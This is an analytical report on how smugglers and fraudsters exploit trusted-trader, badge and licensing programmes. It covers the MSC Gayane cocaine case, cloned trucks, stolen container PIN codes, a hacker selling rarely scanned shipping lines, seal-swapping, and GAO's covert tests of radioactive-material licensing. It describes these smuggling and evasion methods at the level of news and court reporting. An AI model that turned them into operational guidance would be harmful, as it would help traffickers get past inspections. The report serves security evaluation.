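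MSC accepts that officers found almost 20 tons of cocaine, but after an internal investigation it claimed that most of this "was not, and could not have been, loaded at sea". It has not explained publicly where or how it believes that cocaine came aboard. An American official replied that MSC's claim contradicts the facts established in the crew's guilty pleas and sentencing. Prosecutors also obtained radar images from the ship's voyage recorder that showed small boats staying alongside. The official account that the cocaine was loaded at sea looks considerably stronger than MSC's, although eight guilty pleas cannot prove where every bag was loaded.

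### What happened to MSC's certified status

CBP suspended MSC from CTPAT within days, citing the seizures on the Gayane and the Desiree. MSC told customers that the suspension might lead to more inspections of containers from Central and South America, but that it expected no significant disruption, according to The Maritime Executive's *MSC's Preferential Customs Status Suspended Over Cocaine Bust* (2019).

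The suspension lasted 90 days, as FreightWaves' *How shipping giant MSC reacted to billion-dollar cocaine bust* reported from MSC's letter to the trial judge. The airline in GAO's sample lost its status for about twice as long. CBP may have had good reasons for the difference, such as MSC's cooperation or its steps to improve security. But the programme had no written criteria for such decisions, so an outsider cannot tell whether either suspension was proportionate.

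The timing also shows a conflict between running a trusted-trader programme and investigating its members. American agents had suspected MSC crews since 2018 and had made large seizures on two of the company's ships by March 2019, yet MSC kept its certified status until June. An earlier suspension would have brought more inspections, but it might have warned the smugglers that the authorities were watching.

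MSC's business shrank while it was suspended. In August 2019 MSC carried 5.6 per cent less by volume into the United States than a year earlier, and its shipments from Central and South America were down by 38.6 per cent, according to *MSC Suffers Cocaine Hangover as Handling Falls, Status Reinstated* by the trade-data company Panjiva. Panjiva linked the fall to the suspension. The link is plausible, particularly because the largest drop came on the routes where MSC had expected extra inspections. But one month's figures don't show how much of the fall came from losing CTPAT benefits and how much from the scandal itself, which would have given some customers reason to choose another carrier.

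Other consequences were potentially much more expensive. On 4 July 2019 CBP seized the ship (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019). MSC recovered it about a week later by depositing $10 million, providing a $40 million bond and agreeing to tell investigators what it knew about its employees' crimes. The statutory penalty for the drugs is $1,000 an ounce, and the cocaine found on the Gayane, the Carlotta and the Desiree at American ports weighed about 19,930 kilograms (703,000 ounces), which accounts for the more than $700 million CBP was seeking from the company in 2022.

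The government had offered to reduce the penalties substantially if MSC agreed to measures such as rotating crews more often and giving them polygraph tests. MSC decided to contest the penalties instead. In December 2022 prosecutors were still preparing a civil case to claim the ship or a large part of its value, according to the Businessweek investigation. To keep the ship, MSC could argue that it was an innocent owner. It would have to show that it could not have foreseen the smuggling or that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The police warnings of 2016 could matter a great deal to that defence.

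MSC's share of the blame is still disputed. The company told the judge that it "and everyone in it are victims". William McSwain, the U.S. Attorney whose office prosecuted the crew until early 2021, said officials "certainly didn't see MSC as a victim". But American prosecutors were not alleging that MSC's leaders took part in the trafficking or profited from it.

MSC said it would spend more than $100 million on additional security between 2019 and 2024, including guards on ships, remotely monitored cameras, regular searches by dogs and divers, and containers that send an alert when someone opens them. It later put its security spending for 2022 alone at "far in excess of $50 million", according to FreightWaves' *Shipping giant MSC faces more fallout from cocaine cases*. Both figures come from the company, which had an interest in appearing diligent, and they do not measure how much smuggling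 the spending prevented.

The cameras, guards and container alarms at least address the weakness the crew exploited, because they monitor employees after hiring. MSC also stopped using Montenegrin seafarers on ships crossing the Panama Canal, a person familiar with its decisions told Businessweek. This may remove some people the cartel could easily threaten, but it also excludes many honest sailors. It would not have covered three of the eight convicted men, who came from Serbia and Samoa.

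There is little sign that the traffickers chose MSC because of its CTPAT membership. Officials gave other reasons, including the company's dominance on routes from South America to Europe and the many Montenegrins it employed. The cocaine was not meant for the American market, so a lower inspection rate at Philadelphia would only have helped it pass through. The case is good evidence that a certified company can have a smuggling ring among its crew, but much weaker evidence that certified status attracts smugglers.

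### Airline, airport and parcel workers

Pilots, flight attendants and baggage handlers pass through security every working day, so airports check their backgrounds, give them badges, and may then search them less than passengers. Prosecutors have accused several such workers of using this access to carry drugs or money past the checkpoints. Known-shipper status belongs to companies that send freight rather than to individuals, but the cases are relevant because both systems reduce later checks for those who have already passed one.

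In May 2024, federal prosecutors in Chicago charged a flight attendant with helping a Mexico-based trafficking organisation move cash. She held a badge from Known Crewmember, a programme that usually lets airline crew enter an airport's secure area without full passenger screening. Prosecutors allege that she used this access to take drug money from the Midwest to the southern United States and Mexico, according to DEA's *Flight Attendant, Two Bank Employees Charged in Federal Indictment*.

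The organisation allegedly operated from 2018 to 2023 and also moved money by truck and private plane. Prosecutors added the flight attendant and two bank employees to an existing case against 15 other people, which suggests that investigators identified her by investigating the organisation rather than through a search at an airport.

In a 2014 drug-smuggling case in San Diego, prosecutors charged four baggage handlers, all current or former employees of a ground-services company, and seven alleged suppliers, couriers and middlemen. Three of the handlers allegedly used their badges to walk through checkpoints with cocaine and methamphetamine in their backpacks, then handed the drugs to passengers who had already cleared security. The passengers then flew to destinations such as New York, Detroit and Hawaii.

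Agents seized 8 kilograms of cocaine, 18 pounds of methamphetamine and more than $100,000 during a year-long investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Baggage Handlers At San Diego International Airport Charged With Smuggling Drugs*. If the charges are accurate, searching a random share of the staff might have helped, but screening the passengers more thoroughly would not have, because the passengers carried nothing illegal until they were past the checkpoint.

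In Dallas, prosecutors charged ten people in May 2018 with using their jobs at Dallas/Fort Worth International Airport to get packages around security and onto commercial flights. The alleged scheme had begun about 21 months earlier, in August 2016. The defendants moved 66 kilograms of what they believed was methamphetamine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ten Individuals Charged for Conspiring to Traffic Contraband*, but the drugs were fake. Investigators had probably supplied them, which would mean the authorities had infiltrated at least part of the scheme.

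One of the Dallas defendants allegedly said he could also transport guns, and there was talk of a higher fee for the plastic explosive C-4. This is a serious concern for any system that gives insiders privileged access, because a worker paid to carry a closed bag may not know what is in it, and a route set up for drugs can also be used for weapons.

In the Tucson case, a state grand jury in Arizona indicted 11 people in December 2019, four of them employees of the parcel company United Parcel Service (UPS). The employees and three associates reportedly used closed business accounts to send drugs across the country undetected, according to ICE's *11 defendants arraigned in drug-trafficking ring involving UPS employees* (2019).

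The Tucson investigation began in 2017. Undercover officers sent and received packages through the alleged ring between November 2018 and June 2019, and agents intercepted one parcel that reportedly contained 12.6 pounds of marijuana. If the accounts had once belonged to genuine customers, the case would involve both insiders and the use of another customer's trusted status. It would also suggest a simple precaution for any business with trusted customers, which is to prevent anyone, including its own staff, from using a customer's account after it closes.

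Prosecutors or investigators gave all four accounts when they announced charges, and a charge is not proof of guilt. These accounts are weaker evidence than the Gayane record, where the defendants admitted what they had done and a judge sentenced them.

### Customs and border officers

A corrupt official can undo a trusted-trader programme without corrupting any company in it. One Rotterdam customs officer has been accused of recording a container as checked when it was not. If an officer did that, colleagues would later see a completed inspection in the system and have less reason to open the container. The false record would also make the authority's inspection figures less reliable.

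In 2024 a federal jury in San Diego found Leonard Darnell George, a CBP officer at the San Ysidro border crossing, guilty of taking bribes to let vehicles carrying drugs and unauthorised migrants through his lane. In doing so, he removed the check that his own inspection was meant to provide. The judge sentenced him to 23 years in prison, more than three times the longest sentence for any of the Gayane's crew. His case concerned border traffic in general rather than the cargo of certified companies, so it is not evidence of whether CTPAT works.

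Smugglers who have bribed the right officer no longer need a certified company. Customs authorities can make such bribes less useful by assigning officers to lanes at short notice, or by having a second person confirm some inspections. Both measures take time, which trusted-trader programmes are supposed to save.

### What one ship did to the national figures

The Gayane case shows that eight people could load and hide 20 tons of cocaine on a certified carrier's ship without anyone in the company's management being convicted. It is poor evidence of how often such schemes happen, and the seizure's effect on American drug statistics illustrates why.

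Reported cocaine seizures in the United States rose 70 per cent, from 26,585 kilograms in 2018 to 45,241 kilograms in 2019. Without the Gayane, the increase would have been a little under 3 per cent, so the totals alone don't show that smuggling surged. At least one of the same men later admitted to loading cocaine on the ship's previous voyage, but that voyage added nothing to the totals because officers searched the ship only after the later one.

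Investigators also find more cases where they look harder. By early 2019 American agents were concentrating on MSC's ships, which made the next seizure more likely to be on one of them. MSC also provided almost half of all container capacity between South America's Pacific coast and Europe by 2019, so it would appear in about half of the cases on those routes even if its crews were no more corrupt than anyone else's.

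The airport cases have the same limitation. Three sets of charges are not enough to calculate the rate of corruption among badge holders without knowing how many people held badges, how often they were searched and how many carried drugs without getting caught. Airports could supply the first two numbers. Estimating the third would require regularly searching a random sample of staff and recording the searches that found nothing, which criminal investigators have no reason to do.

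## Court cases and police studies: front companies, stolen identities and hijacked cargo

The crew of the MSC Gayane borrowed other companies' status by hiding cocaine in their cargo. Smugglers have also borrowed status without a ship's crew, by copying the look of real carriers' trucks, buying the codes that release containers from a port, and paying a hacker to find companies whose cargo is seldom scanned. The hacker's clients clearly wanted the lighter inspection that a good record brings, but none of these cases proves that a formal certificate was decisive.

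### Drugs in another company's container

*Drug crime in the Port of Rotterdam* (Staring, Bisschop and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs how cocaine passes through Europe's largest port. The city, the police, the public prosecutor and customs commissioned the study from Erasmus University Rotterdam. The researchers interviewed people who work in and around the port, held three focus groups, visited Rotterdam, Antwerp and Hamburg, and read the files of ten police investigations from 2013 to 2017. They used this material to write "crime scripts", which set out the decisions smugglers have to make at each stage.

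They found that smugglers face two bottlenecks once the drugs reach the port: getting them past inspection and then getting them out. Using a genuine company's container helps with inspection but makes retrieval harder, because the real owner is expecting the container and the smugglers must reach it first.

In the "rip-off" method, accomplices in the exporting country put the drugs into a container, for example in sports bags just behind the doors, and others remove them at the port of arrival. In the "switch" method, smugglers move the drugs from a container that officers have yet to inspect into one that officers have already checked or do not plan to check. Both methods usually need help from a corrupt port employee. A switch exploits the status of one container rather than that of a whole company. If officers have checked the second container, its inspection record is genuine, but the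 drugs were not there at the time.

Smugglers often choose fruit as cover for cocaine. It comes from countries that produce the drug or lie on its route. It also spoils, so ports handle it quickly and may inspect it less. A fruit importer can therefore get some of the benefit of certified status because of what it sells.

How much a smuggler gains from using a trusted company's container depends on how often officers inspect everyone else's. About 7.5 million containers passed through Rotterdam each year at the time of the study. Customs X-rayed 40,000 of them (roughly one in 190) and opened 6,500 (one in 1,150). At those average rates, almost any container would get through, trusted or not. But officers do not choose containers at random. Across the EU, they check about one in ten containers from South America, according to the shipping newspaper TradeWinds, so a cocaine smuggler on that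 route gains much more from using a company that officers rarely check.

CBP described the same practice to CTPAT members at a conference in 2022. In fiscal year 2021, 37 per cent of the illicit drugs seized had been hidden in shipments of legitimate cargo, according to *CTPAT*, a summary by the consultancy CT Strategies. Almost 36 per cent of contraband incidents occurred at the factory. If someone hides drugs there before the container is sealed, the seal will arrive intact, so checking it will not alert officers. CBP classed another 58 of the year's 314 incidents as failures to meet its rules on business partners. These figures do not show how many companies knew about the contraband.

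### Trucks painted to look like a real carrier's

Smugglers can also impersonate a carrier without touching its cargo. They paint a truck in the carrier's colours and copy its registration number onto the door. American officials call this a cloned truck, and CBP told the 2022 conference that cloning was "extremely popular".

In the deadliest known case, 53 migrants died in June 2022 after smugglers carried them to San Antonio, Texas, in a tractor-trailer. The owners of a Texas haulage company told The Texas Tribune (2022) that the truck had the same red colour and the same federal and state numbers as one of theirs. Cameras had recorded the truck at an immigration checkpoint near Laredo, but officials did not say whether the migrants were already inside.

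John Esparza, president of the Texas Trucking Association, thought a truck full of people would have prompted a closer look, because the checkpoints have X-ray machines, dogs and weight sensors. An empty cloned truck with a properly licensed driver could well pass a light inspection. Nothing in the published account suggests that the scheme depended on CTPAT, and the smugglers seem to have needed only a company that looked ordinary.

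Federal regulators receive about 75 reports a year of trucks with copied or stolen numbers, in a system that lists about 660,000 carriers. Esparza believed this was a significant undercount. A carrier has no obvious way of learning that a copy of its truck exists until the copy is involved in a crime or a crash.

Officers can expose a copied truck by reading the vehicle identification number from the engine's computer and checking it against the vehicle registered under the number on the door. According to Esparza, they would probably do so only during a thorough inspection, which often begins because something about the truck looks suspicious. Smugglers copy a respectable truck to avoid that suspicion. Checking every truck this way would expose the copies, but it would take more time than the authorities have so far been willing to spend.

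A driver's answers can expose a copied company truck. In August 2024 a trooper near Del Rio stopped what looked like a delivery truck from the home-improvement chain Lowe's. The driver's account of his journey did not make sense, and he agreed to a search. Troopers found 17 people in a hidden compartment, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS) statement *DPS Discovers 17 Illegal Immigrants Crammed Inside Hidden Compartment* (2024). The disguise presumably helped because a delivery truck attracts little notice on a Texas highway.

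Other smugglers use a real truck. In June 2026 the authorities in Webb County, Texas, jailed a man in a case involving a stolen truck tractor. Investigators had determined that someone used it twice to take migrants to San Antonio, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram (2026). The charges were unauthorised use of a vehicle and criminal mischief, not smuggling. Officers could not detect a stolen truck by comparing the numbers, because the numbers would match. They would depend on the owner having reported the theft.

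### The Webb County stop of May 2026

A case from the same county first appeared to involve a certified carrier's own truck. *20 illegals found in CTPAT truck led by former TXTA Chairman*, from the trade publication FreightWaves, described a Laredo company with 250 trucks, a satisfactory safety rating and CTPAT certification. FreightWaves said the carrier had passed every screening tool in the industry, and asked how good a carrier's record must be to pass screening. That summary did not name the carrier, but the county, the number of people and their hiding place match a stop on 18 May 2026.

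Just after six that evening, a trooper pulled over a white Volvo truck tractor on Interstate 35. The driver tried to run, and the trooper arrested him. Twenty people from Mexico and Guatemala, four of them minors, were in the sleeping area behind the seats. The authorities charged the driver with evading arrest and smuggling of persons.

One version of Texas DPS's *DPS Finds 20 Illegal Immigrants Inside Truck Tractor in Webb Co* (2026) describes the vehicle simply as a truck tractor. Another version, dated 26 May and apparently a correction, adds that the department's investigation found the truck to be "a cloned vehicle". The next day, FOX 7 Austin's *Texas DPS arrests driver after 20 migrants discovered inside semi on I-35* (2026) carried a statement from the carrier Super Transport International, which said the Volvo had never been part of its fleet. The company said its own truck with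 those markings was a Kenworth that had been working in another state at the time.

The carrier has an obvious interest in saying so, but the police reached the same conclusion about the truck. If this was the company FreightWaves meant, better vetting of its owners, finances or staff would not have prevented the smuggling. A quick way for roadside officers to check whether the truck belonged to the company named on its door would have been useful.

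It is also unclear whether the carrier's certified status helped the smugglers. CTPAT reduces inspections at the border, but the trooper stopped this truck on a highway inside Texas. No published account shows that the truck had used a FAST lane or that an officer had waved it through because of its markings. The smugglers may have picked the company because its trucks are common around Laredo.

The mistake in the first reports could distort a count of trusted-trader programme abuses. A list compiled that week would have included a certified carrier caught smuggling people, when the carrier was probably a victim. CBP's own incident log was vulnerable to the same error.

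### Stolen container codes

Smugglers who have hidden drugs in a stranger's container have to get them out of the port. They used to send in crews to break into the container, or have people wait inside another container, sometimes for days, until the shipment arrived. Since about 2018, many have found it easier to impersonate the company due to collect the container.

When a customer has paid for transport, the shipping company assigns the container a reference code, often called a PIN code. A driver who gives the right code and the accompanying documents can take the container away. Terminals treat the code as evidence that the driver is working for the rightful recipient, although it proves only that the driver knows the code.

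In 2018, Rotterdam's port authorities noticed that more containers were disappearing or turning up in the wrong place. Traffickers had been getting the codes needed to collect containers from corrupt employees or by hacking. Europol and a committee representing the ports of Antwerp, Rotterdam and Hamburg/Bremerhaven published a joint analysis of the practice on 5 April 2023, according to eucrim. Europol estimated that traffickers had used the method to move at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through Antwerp and Rotterdam.

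Code fraud needs fewer people than older methods, which could involve crane operators, managers and others inside the port, any of whom might talk or make a mistake. The gang needs one employee who can see the code and one driver, according to the Europol report as quoted by TradeWinds. That employee need not work at the port, because importers, shipping companies, freight forwarders and shipping agents can all see the codes.

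*Inside Job*, an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of journalists, reports that as many as 10,000 people had access to the codes in some shipping companies. An internal Europol report that OCCRP obtained put the price of a code at between 20,000 and 300,000 euros. Jan Janse, the Rotterdam port police chief, told OCCRP that recruiters approach employees repeatedly, in the supermarket for example, and sometimes mention where an employee's children go to school. When so many people have access, it is very unlikely that all of them will refuse.

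The 200 tonnes is an estimate rather than a count of seizures, and the true figure could be much higher. Some drivers unload the drugs and then deliver the container to its proper destination, so the importer has nothing to report. Even so, code fraud probably accounts for a minority of the trade. Officers seized almost 160 tonnes of cocaine at the two ports in 2022, and experts quoted in the internal report thought this was less than a third of what entered, which implies more than 480 tonnes that year. The estimate for code fraud covers five years from 2018, so it averages 40 tonnes a year, less than a tenth of the 2022 total.

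The practice may be older than 2018, and the port may have noticed it that year because it was becoming common. One of the ten police files that Staring and colleagues studied, all from 2017 or earlier, concerned a planner at a transport company who had passed container numbers and PIN codes to smugglers.

Certified status plays no direct part in this fraud, because a stolen code works equally well for any importer's container. The code only helps smugglers retrieve the container, so they still want one that officers are unlikely to inspect. One man in the Netherlands offered to arrange both the retrieval and a container that was unlikely to be inspected.

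### The hacker who looked for companies that officers rarely scanned

In February 2020, police in the Costa Rican port of Limón found 3.8 tonnes of cocaine in a container of ornamental plants. Dutch police later broke into SkyECC, an encrypted messaging service, and read how a hacker named Davy de Valk had helped arrange the shipment. OCCRP and its Czech partner reconstructed his work from court records, police reports and a security company's forensic analysis.

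De Valk followed the scanning history of companies that regularly shipped goods to Rotterdam and learned whose containers officers rarely checked. He recommended those companies to traffickers as "my lines". If a container reached Rotterdam, he would cancel the real haulier's collection and forge a transport order so that his clients' driver could pick it up. He charged 500,000 euros for the whole service. For a load the size of the one in Limón, that is about 130 euros a kilogram.

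For that shipment he had chosen a well-known Dutch plant company that regularly imported containers from Costa Rica. Nobody accused the company of wrongdoing. In one message he told his client that the container was easy to load because it was not full. In another, which the court cited, he described the service as a company "that doesn't go through scan" and a pick-up without problems.

De Valk's messages are unusually good evidence of motive. Most accounts of smugglers seeking out trusted companies rely on what officials or experts believe, as the American reports of 2009 did. De Valk was selling his customers a low inspection rate, in messages he thought nobody else would read. He could have exaggerated to win business, but the court found that he had been able to monitor how containers were scanned.

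It is unclear from the messages why officers left those companies alone. Some may have held AEO status, while others may have shipped similar goods for years without trouble, which would lower their assessed risk in any system based on past behaviour. De Valk did not need to know the reason. His method suggests that keeping the names of certified companies secret, as CBP has tried to do, gives limited protection once somebody can see which containers officers scan.

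The plan failed when Costa Rican police noticed during a routine control that the container's weight did not match its declared weight. That check had nothing to do with the company's reputation. The container never reached Rotterdam, so we cannot tell from this case whether officers there would have let it through.

The court also convicted de Valk of helping with a shipment of more than 200 kilograms, which police found in a container of wine in Rotterdam in 2020. Later that year he gained access to the network of an Antwerp terminal through an office clerk, who said someone had offered her 10,000 euros to plug a USB stick into her work computer. A Belgian court convicted her. De Valk could still get into the system in April 2021, though the Dutch court noted no evidence that he took part in further trafficking after the break-in.

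A security consultant who reviewed the attack for OCCRP called it "pretty low skill work". He said it would have set off plenty of alerts if the terminal's systems had been set up to detect it. De Valk claimed he was researching a video game and had sold the traffickers bad information. The judges found this completely implausible and in 2022 sentenced him to ten years in prison. His lawyers did not reply when OCCRP asked whether he would appeal.

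### Which workers smugglers approach

De Valk's clerk fits the pattern in the Rotterdam study, where smugglers wanted people with access to a site or a computer system, who were often quite junior. Staring and colleagues heard that employees regularly received offers of up to thousands of euros to lend out their access cards. Sometimes dozens of people in the logistics process could look up a container's location and contents, many more than needed to, and criminals had already approached many of them.

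In past cases at fruit companies, an employee usually acted without managers or colleagues knowing. The smugglers had researched which of the company's routes they could abuse. Because the importer both employs the insider and owns the cargo, an outside investigator might find it hard to tell at first whether the company was a victim or an accomplice.

Employers screened too few workers and didn't recheck them enough after hiring. About 40 per cent of workers in industry, maintenance and transport were on temporary contracts, and few of them had a thorough integrity check. Permanent staff usually had to show a certificate of good conduct when hired, but often nobody checked them again. A company that suspected an employee of helping smugglers might let the person go without telling other firms, sometimes to protect its reputation, and another firm in the port could then hire them.

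Some employees sold criminals the locations of containers and also advised them on how to avoid inspection. The researchers thought this advice probably did more harm than tips about individual containers. Such advice can help with many shipments, whereas a stolen code works for only one. In one file the adviser was a corrupt customs officer. Customs later separated choosing inspections from carrying them out. It also selects some containers at random, so criminals cannot use a leaked risk profile to predict those inspections.

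### Companies that smugglers own or control

The Rotterdam researchers distinguished companies that don't know smugglers are using their cargo from those that cooperate deliberately and those that smugglers set up for the purpose. They had much less to report about the last two. Some interviewees suspected parts of the textile trade, where certain firms seemed to do hardly any regular business, but the researchers said that such sectors had hardly been documented.

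They considered a company's finances a possible but inconclusive sign. A small haulier that is short of money may be open to an offer from smugglers, or may just be struggling in a fiercely competitive market. Prices that make no sense given the firm's costs and investments are a better clue, but only an official who knows the market well would recognise them. Rotterdam's port authority had begun to screen prospective tenants more broadly, with help from the police, and to monitor companies after they moved in. The monitoring is more useful than the screening against a firm that starts out honest and later changes hands.

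The study's police files contain few guilty owners, but they probably understate how often owners are involved. Investigators in the port tended to catch the young men sent to collect the drugs, and one officer told the researchers that he did not do long investigations of the organisations behind them. Proving that a director knew about the cocaine takes much longer than arresting someone carrying it.

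American prosecutors charged nine people in a case at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach with conspiring to import $200 million worth of counterfeit and other illegal goods from China, according to FreightWaves' *Logistics workers charged with importing $200M in fake goods*. The defendants include owners of logistics businesses, a manager and a truck driver. Eight were under arrest when prosecutors announced the charges, and the ninth was a fugitive. Seven had pleaded not guilty.

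Between August 2023 and June 2024, CBP selected certain containers for inspection. Before officers could open them, drivers took the containers to warehouses or other places the defendants controlled. People there broke the security seals, replaced the contraband with harmless cargo and attached counterfeit seals so the containers would look unopened when they reached CBP.

If the allegations are true, a higher inspection rate would not have stopped this scheme, since CBP had already picked out the right containers. Certified status would have made no difference either. The weakness was that CBP relied on private hauliers to carry suspect cargo to inspection, with only a seal to show that nobody had touched it. A false clean result might also make the importer's next shipment look safer than it was.

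CBP's agriculture specialists made the first discovery in 2023 during a routine examination of a container. Investigators say they have since seized $1.3 billion worth of goods in this and other seal-swapping operations, so the practice seems to have gone well beyond one group of defendants.

None of these cases shows a certified company's owner using its status to smuggle, but criminal courts may be a poor place to look for that evidence. Prosecutors have to prove that a cocaine importer knew about the drugs, but his guilt doesn't depend on how lightly officers inspected the container. They therefore have little reason to establish whether his company was in a trusted-trader programme or how far that lowered its risk score, and court records could include a certified front company without mentioning its certification.

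The cases also all involve sea or road freight, so they provide no evidence of how often smugglers invent or take over a known shipper in air cargo. Even if no one had been prosecuted over air cargo, the reason would be unclear. Smugglers might have little use for the status in the United States, where known shippers' cargo is screened anyway, or false shippers might be going undetected. An auditor who applies under an invented company name can test the vetting more directly.

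## Covert tests: whether a false company can pass the vetting

Unlike a court case, a covert test can show how many attempts officials missed, because the tester knows about every attempt. GAO has run several such tests on the licensing of companies that buy radioactive materials, a vetting system that resembles a trusted-trader programme.

Hospitals, builders and oil companies use radioactive materials every day, but terrorists could spread them with explosives in a "dirty bomb". The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers in some states, and state regulators license them in the rest. In both systems, an official has to decide whether an unfamiliar applicant is a genuine business. Sellers then rely on the licence, much as customs officers rely on a trader's certified status.

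### A company that existed only on paper

In 2003 GAO recommended that NRC verify, by inspection or other means, that buyers would use the materials as they claimed. NRC issued new guidance in late 2006, and GAO set out to test it. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, described how investigators incorporated two companies with no staff, premises or business and sent almost identical applications to NRC and to one state regulator.

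An NRC examiner called nine days later to ask for corrections. Among other things, the company had to certify that it would return its equipment to its office between jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed the certification, and NRC issued the licence about four weeks after they had applied. NRC's guidance listed 12 checks, such as searching for the company online, but examiners could skip them if they saw no reason for suspicion.

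The state examiner said she would visit the company's office before granting a licence, as her department did with all new applicants. The investigators then withdrew the application and never found out what she would have concluded, but a company with only a post office box for an address had little chance of passing.

The investigators then used an altered copy of the NRC licence to obtain offers from two suppliers for more material than NRC had approved. A representative of one supplier told them that his firm did not check customers' licences with NRC. The false company had therefore passed both the regulator's vetting and the suppliers' check of the licence.

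On 1 June 2007, GAO told NRC what it had done. NRC suspended this type of licensing and issued interim guidance on 12 June. A month later NRC (2007) announced that it would visit every new applicant or require them to appear in person, although it maintained that the materials posed little risk. In 2008 it dropped its "good faith presumption", under which examiners assumed applicants were honest, and told its offices to visit all unknown applicants. GAO's written recommendation had not brought about these changes in four years.

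### Three empty offices

GAO tested the new rules in the first half of 2015, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. This time, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three companies in three states and rented vacant space for each. They did nothing to make the premises look like a working business, because they expected a careful visitor to notice. Two of the three regulators refused a licence and one granted it.

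One of the two regulators that refused asked detailed questions about the company's past business and wanted documents that a real firm would have, such as a state business licence. The day after the visit, its officials reported that they could not verify the work history of the company's radiation safety officer, which the investigators had made up. The other regulator wanted to see secure storage and a site ready for business before issuing anything. Its officials had also noticed that the drawings in the application did not match the building.

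The official who granted the licence accepted the company's promises to build its facilities and hire staff later, and handed over the document at the end of the visit. That official's office had used a longer and more detailed application form than the other two, and had received satisfactory marks in every area of the NRC's latest performance review. One of the regulators that refused had recently been under closer supervision because of problems with its licensing staff. Three offices are too few to prove that such reviews are useless, but this office made the mistake despite its longer form and good marks.

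The value of a site visit therefore depends on the checks that go with it. The officials who refused the applicant asked for things it could not produce on the spot, or checked its claims elsewhere. After GAO revealed the test in October 2015, NRC wrote to the 37 states that issue their own licences about the importance of these checks and trained examiners to conduct visits. It also set up two working groups with the states to look at the remaining weaknesses.

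### Forged licences

For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators sent a forged licence to two American sellers on behalf of shell companies, without applying for a real one. Both sellers accepted payment and shipped the radioactive material. The investigators refused the deliveries, so the material never left the control of the shipper or seller. No regulator vetted the companies, so the test was about false credentials rather than whether a false company can pass vetting.

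Sellers of the most dangerous quantities must confirm a buyer's licence with the regulator. GAO had ordered a smaller quantity, so its sellers could rely on a copy of the licence. When GAO also tried to arrange an import, a foreign seller contacted the state regulator, even though no American rule required it to and it stood to lose the sale. The regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI, and GAO abandoned the purchase. Including this seller, two of the three sellers accepted the forged licence.

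NRC agreed that sellers should verify these licences but refused to order it immediately. It argued that GAO had concentrated on the consequences of an attack without properly weighing how likely one was. In March 2024 the agency's commissioners could not reach a decision on a draft rule, and GAO recorded no further action as of March 2026. NRC had also postponed work on licences that would be harder to forge, and expected to finish it in early 2027. Its quick response in 2007 was evidently not typical. According to another GAO report, *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, by 2024 NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made to it since 2012.

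### False identities at the ports

GAO has also tested the Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC), a card that lets individual port workers enter secure areas of American ports without an escort, if the port also agrees. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks each applicant's background and had issued about 1.6 million cards by January 2011.

GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2011) describes how investigators applied for the credential with counterfeit or fraudulently obtained identity documents. They claimed to have been born in the United States, had their photographs and fingerprints taken, and received genuine cards. The fingerprint check only compared applicants with the FBI's criminal records, so it could not confirm that a person without a record was using their real name.

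Investigators then entered several ports using these cards, counterfeit cards and invented reasons for their visit. They did not get in unescorted at ports that also required their own identity card. TSA and Coast Guard officials replied that a TWIC holder is also supposed to need a business reason to enter. The Department of Homeland Security's Screening Coordination Office added that a port might have other security, such as guards, cameras and locked gates. But GAO found that ports did not always require a genuine card and a legitimate business reason, and that having a card made the investigators look legitimate.

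GAO does not report the total number of attempts, so these tests do not yield a success rate. But they show that few detected cases do not prove that fraud is rare. In about 1,676,000 enrolments, TSA's background checks had identified 18 possible frauds, all related to immigration. They had found no identity fraud of any other kind, although GAO's investigators had just committed some undetected. The low number of incidents in CTPAT's records could also reflect undetected cases.

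### What one success in three attempts can show

In 2015 one of GAO's three false companies obtained a licence, a success rate of 33 per cent. The true rate, meaning the share that would succeed if GAO repeated the same test many times, might be quite different. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from 0.8 to 90.6 per cent by the standard exact method.

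The calculation gives the true success rates at which the observed result would become very unlikely. If each application succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in three is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. This is 2.5 per cent when *p* is 0.8 per cent, so one success would be surprising if the true rate were lower. The probability of no more than one success is (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)². This is 2.5 per cent when *p* is 90.6 per cent, so two refusals would be surprising if the true rate were higher.

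In plain terms, the test rules out vetting that almost never fails and vetting that almost always fails, but very little in between. The other tests also leave very wide ranges:

| Test | Attempts | Successes | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications, 2007 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 99% |
| Licence applications, 2015 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 to 90.6% |
| Purchases from American sellers with a forged licence, 2021–2022 | 2 | 2 | 16 to 100% |

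NRC changed its procedure between the 2007 and 2015 applications, so combining them into one sample would be wrong. The results also cannot show whether the change improved vetting, because one licence from two applications in 2007 and one from three in 2015 are too similar, given such small numbers.

If all three regulators had refused in 2015, the result would have been little more informative, because the interval would still have run from 0 to 71 per cent. With 30 applications and 10 successes, it would narrow to between 17 and 53 per cent, which is still wide but enough to show that the problem was common.

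These intervals also assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result does not affect another. For the 2015 test, GAO favoured states that issued many licences of the relevant type instead of choosing at random, and one of the states had a history of weak regulation. The interval for that test therefore applies, at best, to similar applications in similar offices.

For these reasons, nobody should quote "one in three" as the rate at which false companies pass. The tests still show that a company with an empty office could get a licence, since a single success is enough to prove that.

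### How far the results apply to smugglers and cargo

GAO's investigators may have been better at passing the vetting than most criminals. They knew how federal agencies work, and one of them took a radiation safety course. Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008) reports that, according to a panel that reviewed NRC's licensing, the investigators knew every step the agency would take because NRC had published its procedure. Anyone else could have read the same guidance, and the panel recommended that NRC remove details that would help a malicious applicant.

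In other ways the investigators were much weaker opponents than a well-funded trafficking group. They used a post office box in 2007 and left their offices empty in 2015, although furnishing one and hiring a few people would have been an obvious improvement. They also had no need to bribe or threaten anyone. But they did not risk prison, and a real criminal might give up as soon as an official proposed a visit. It is hard to say which difference matters most, so the investigators' success rates can't safely be treated as a minimum or a maximum for smugglers.

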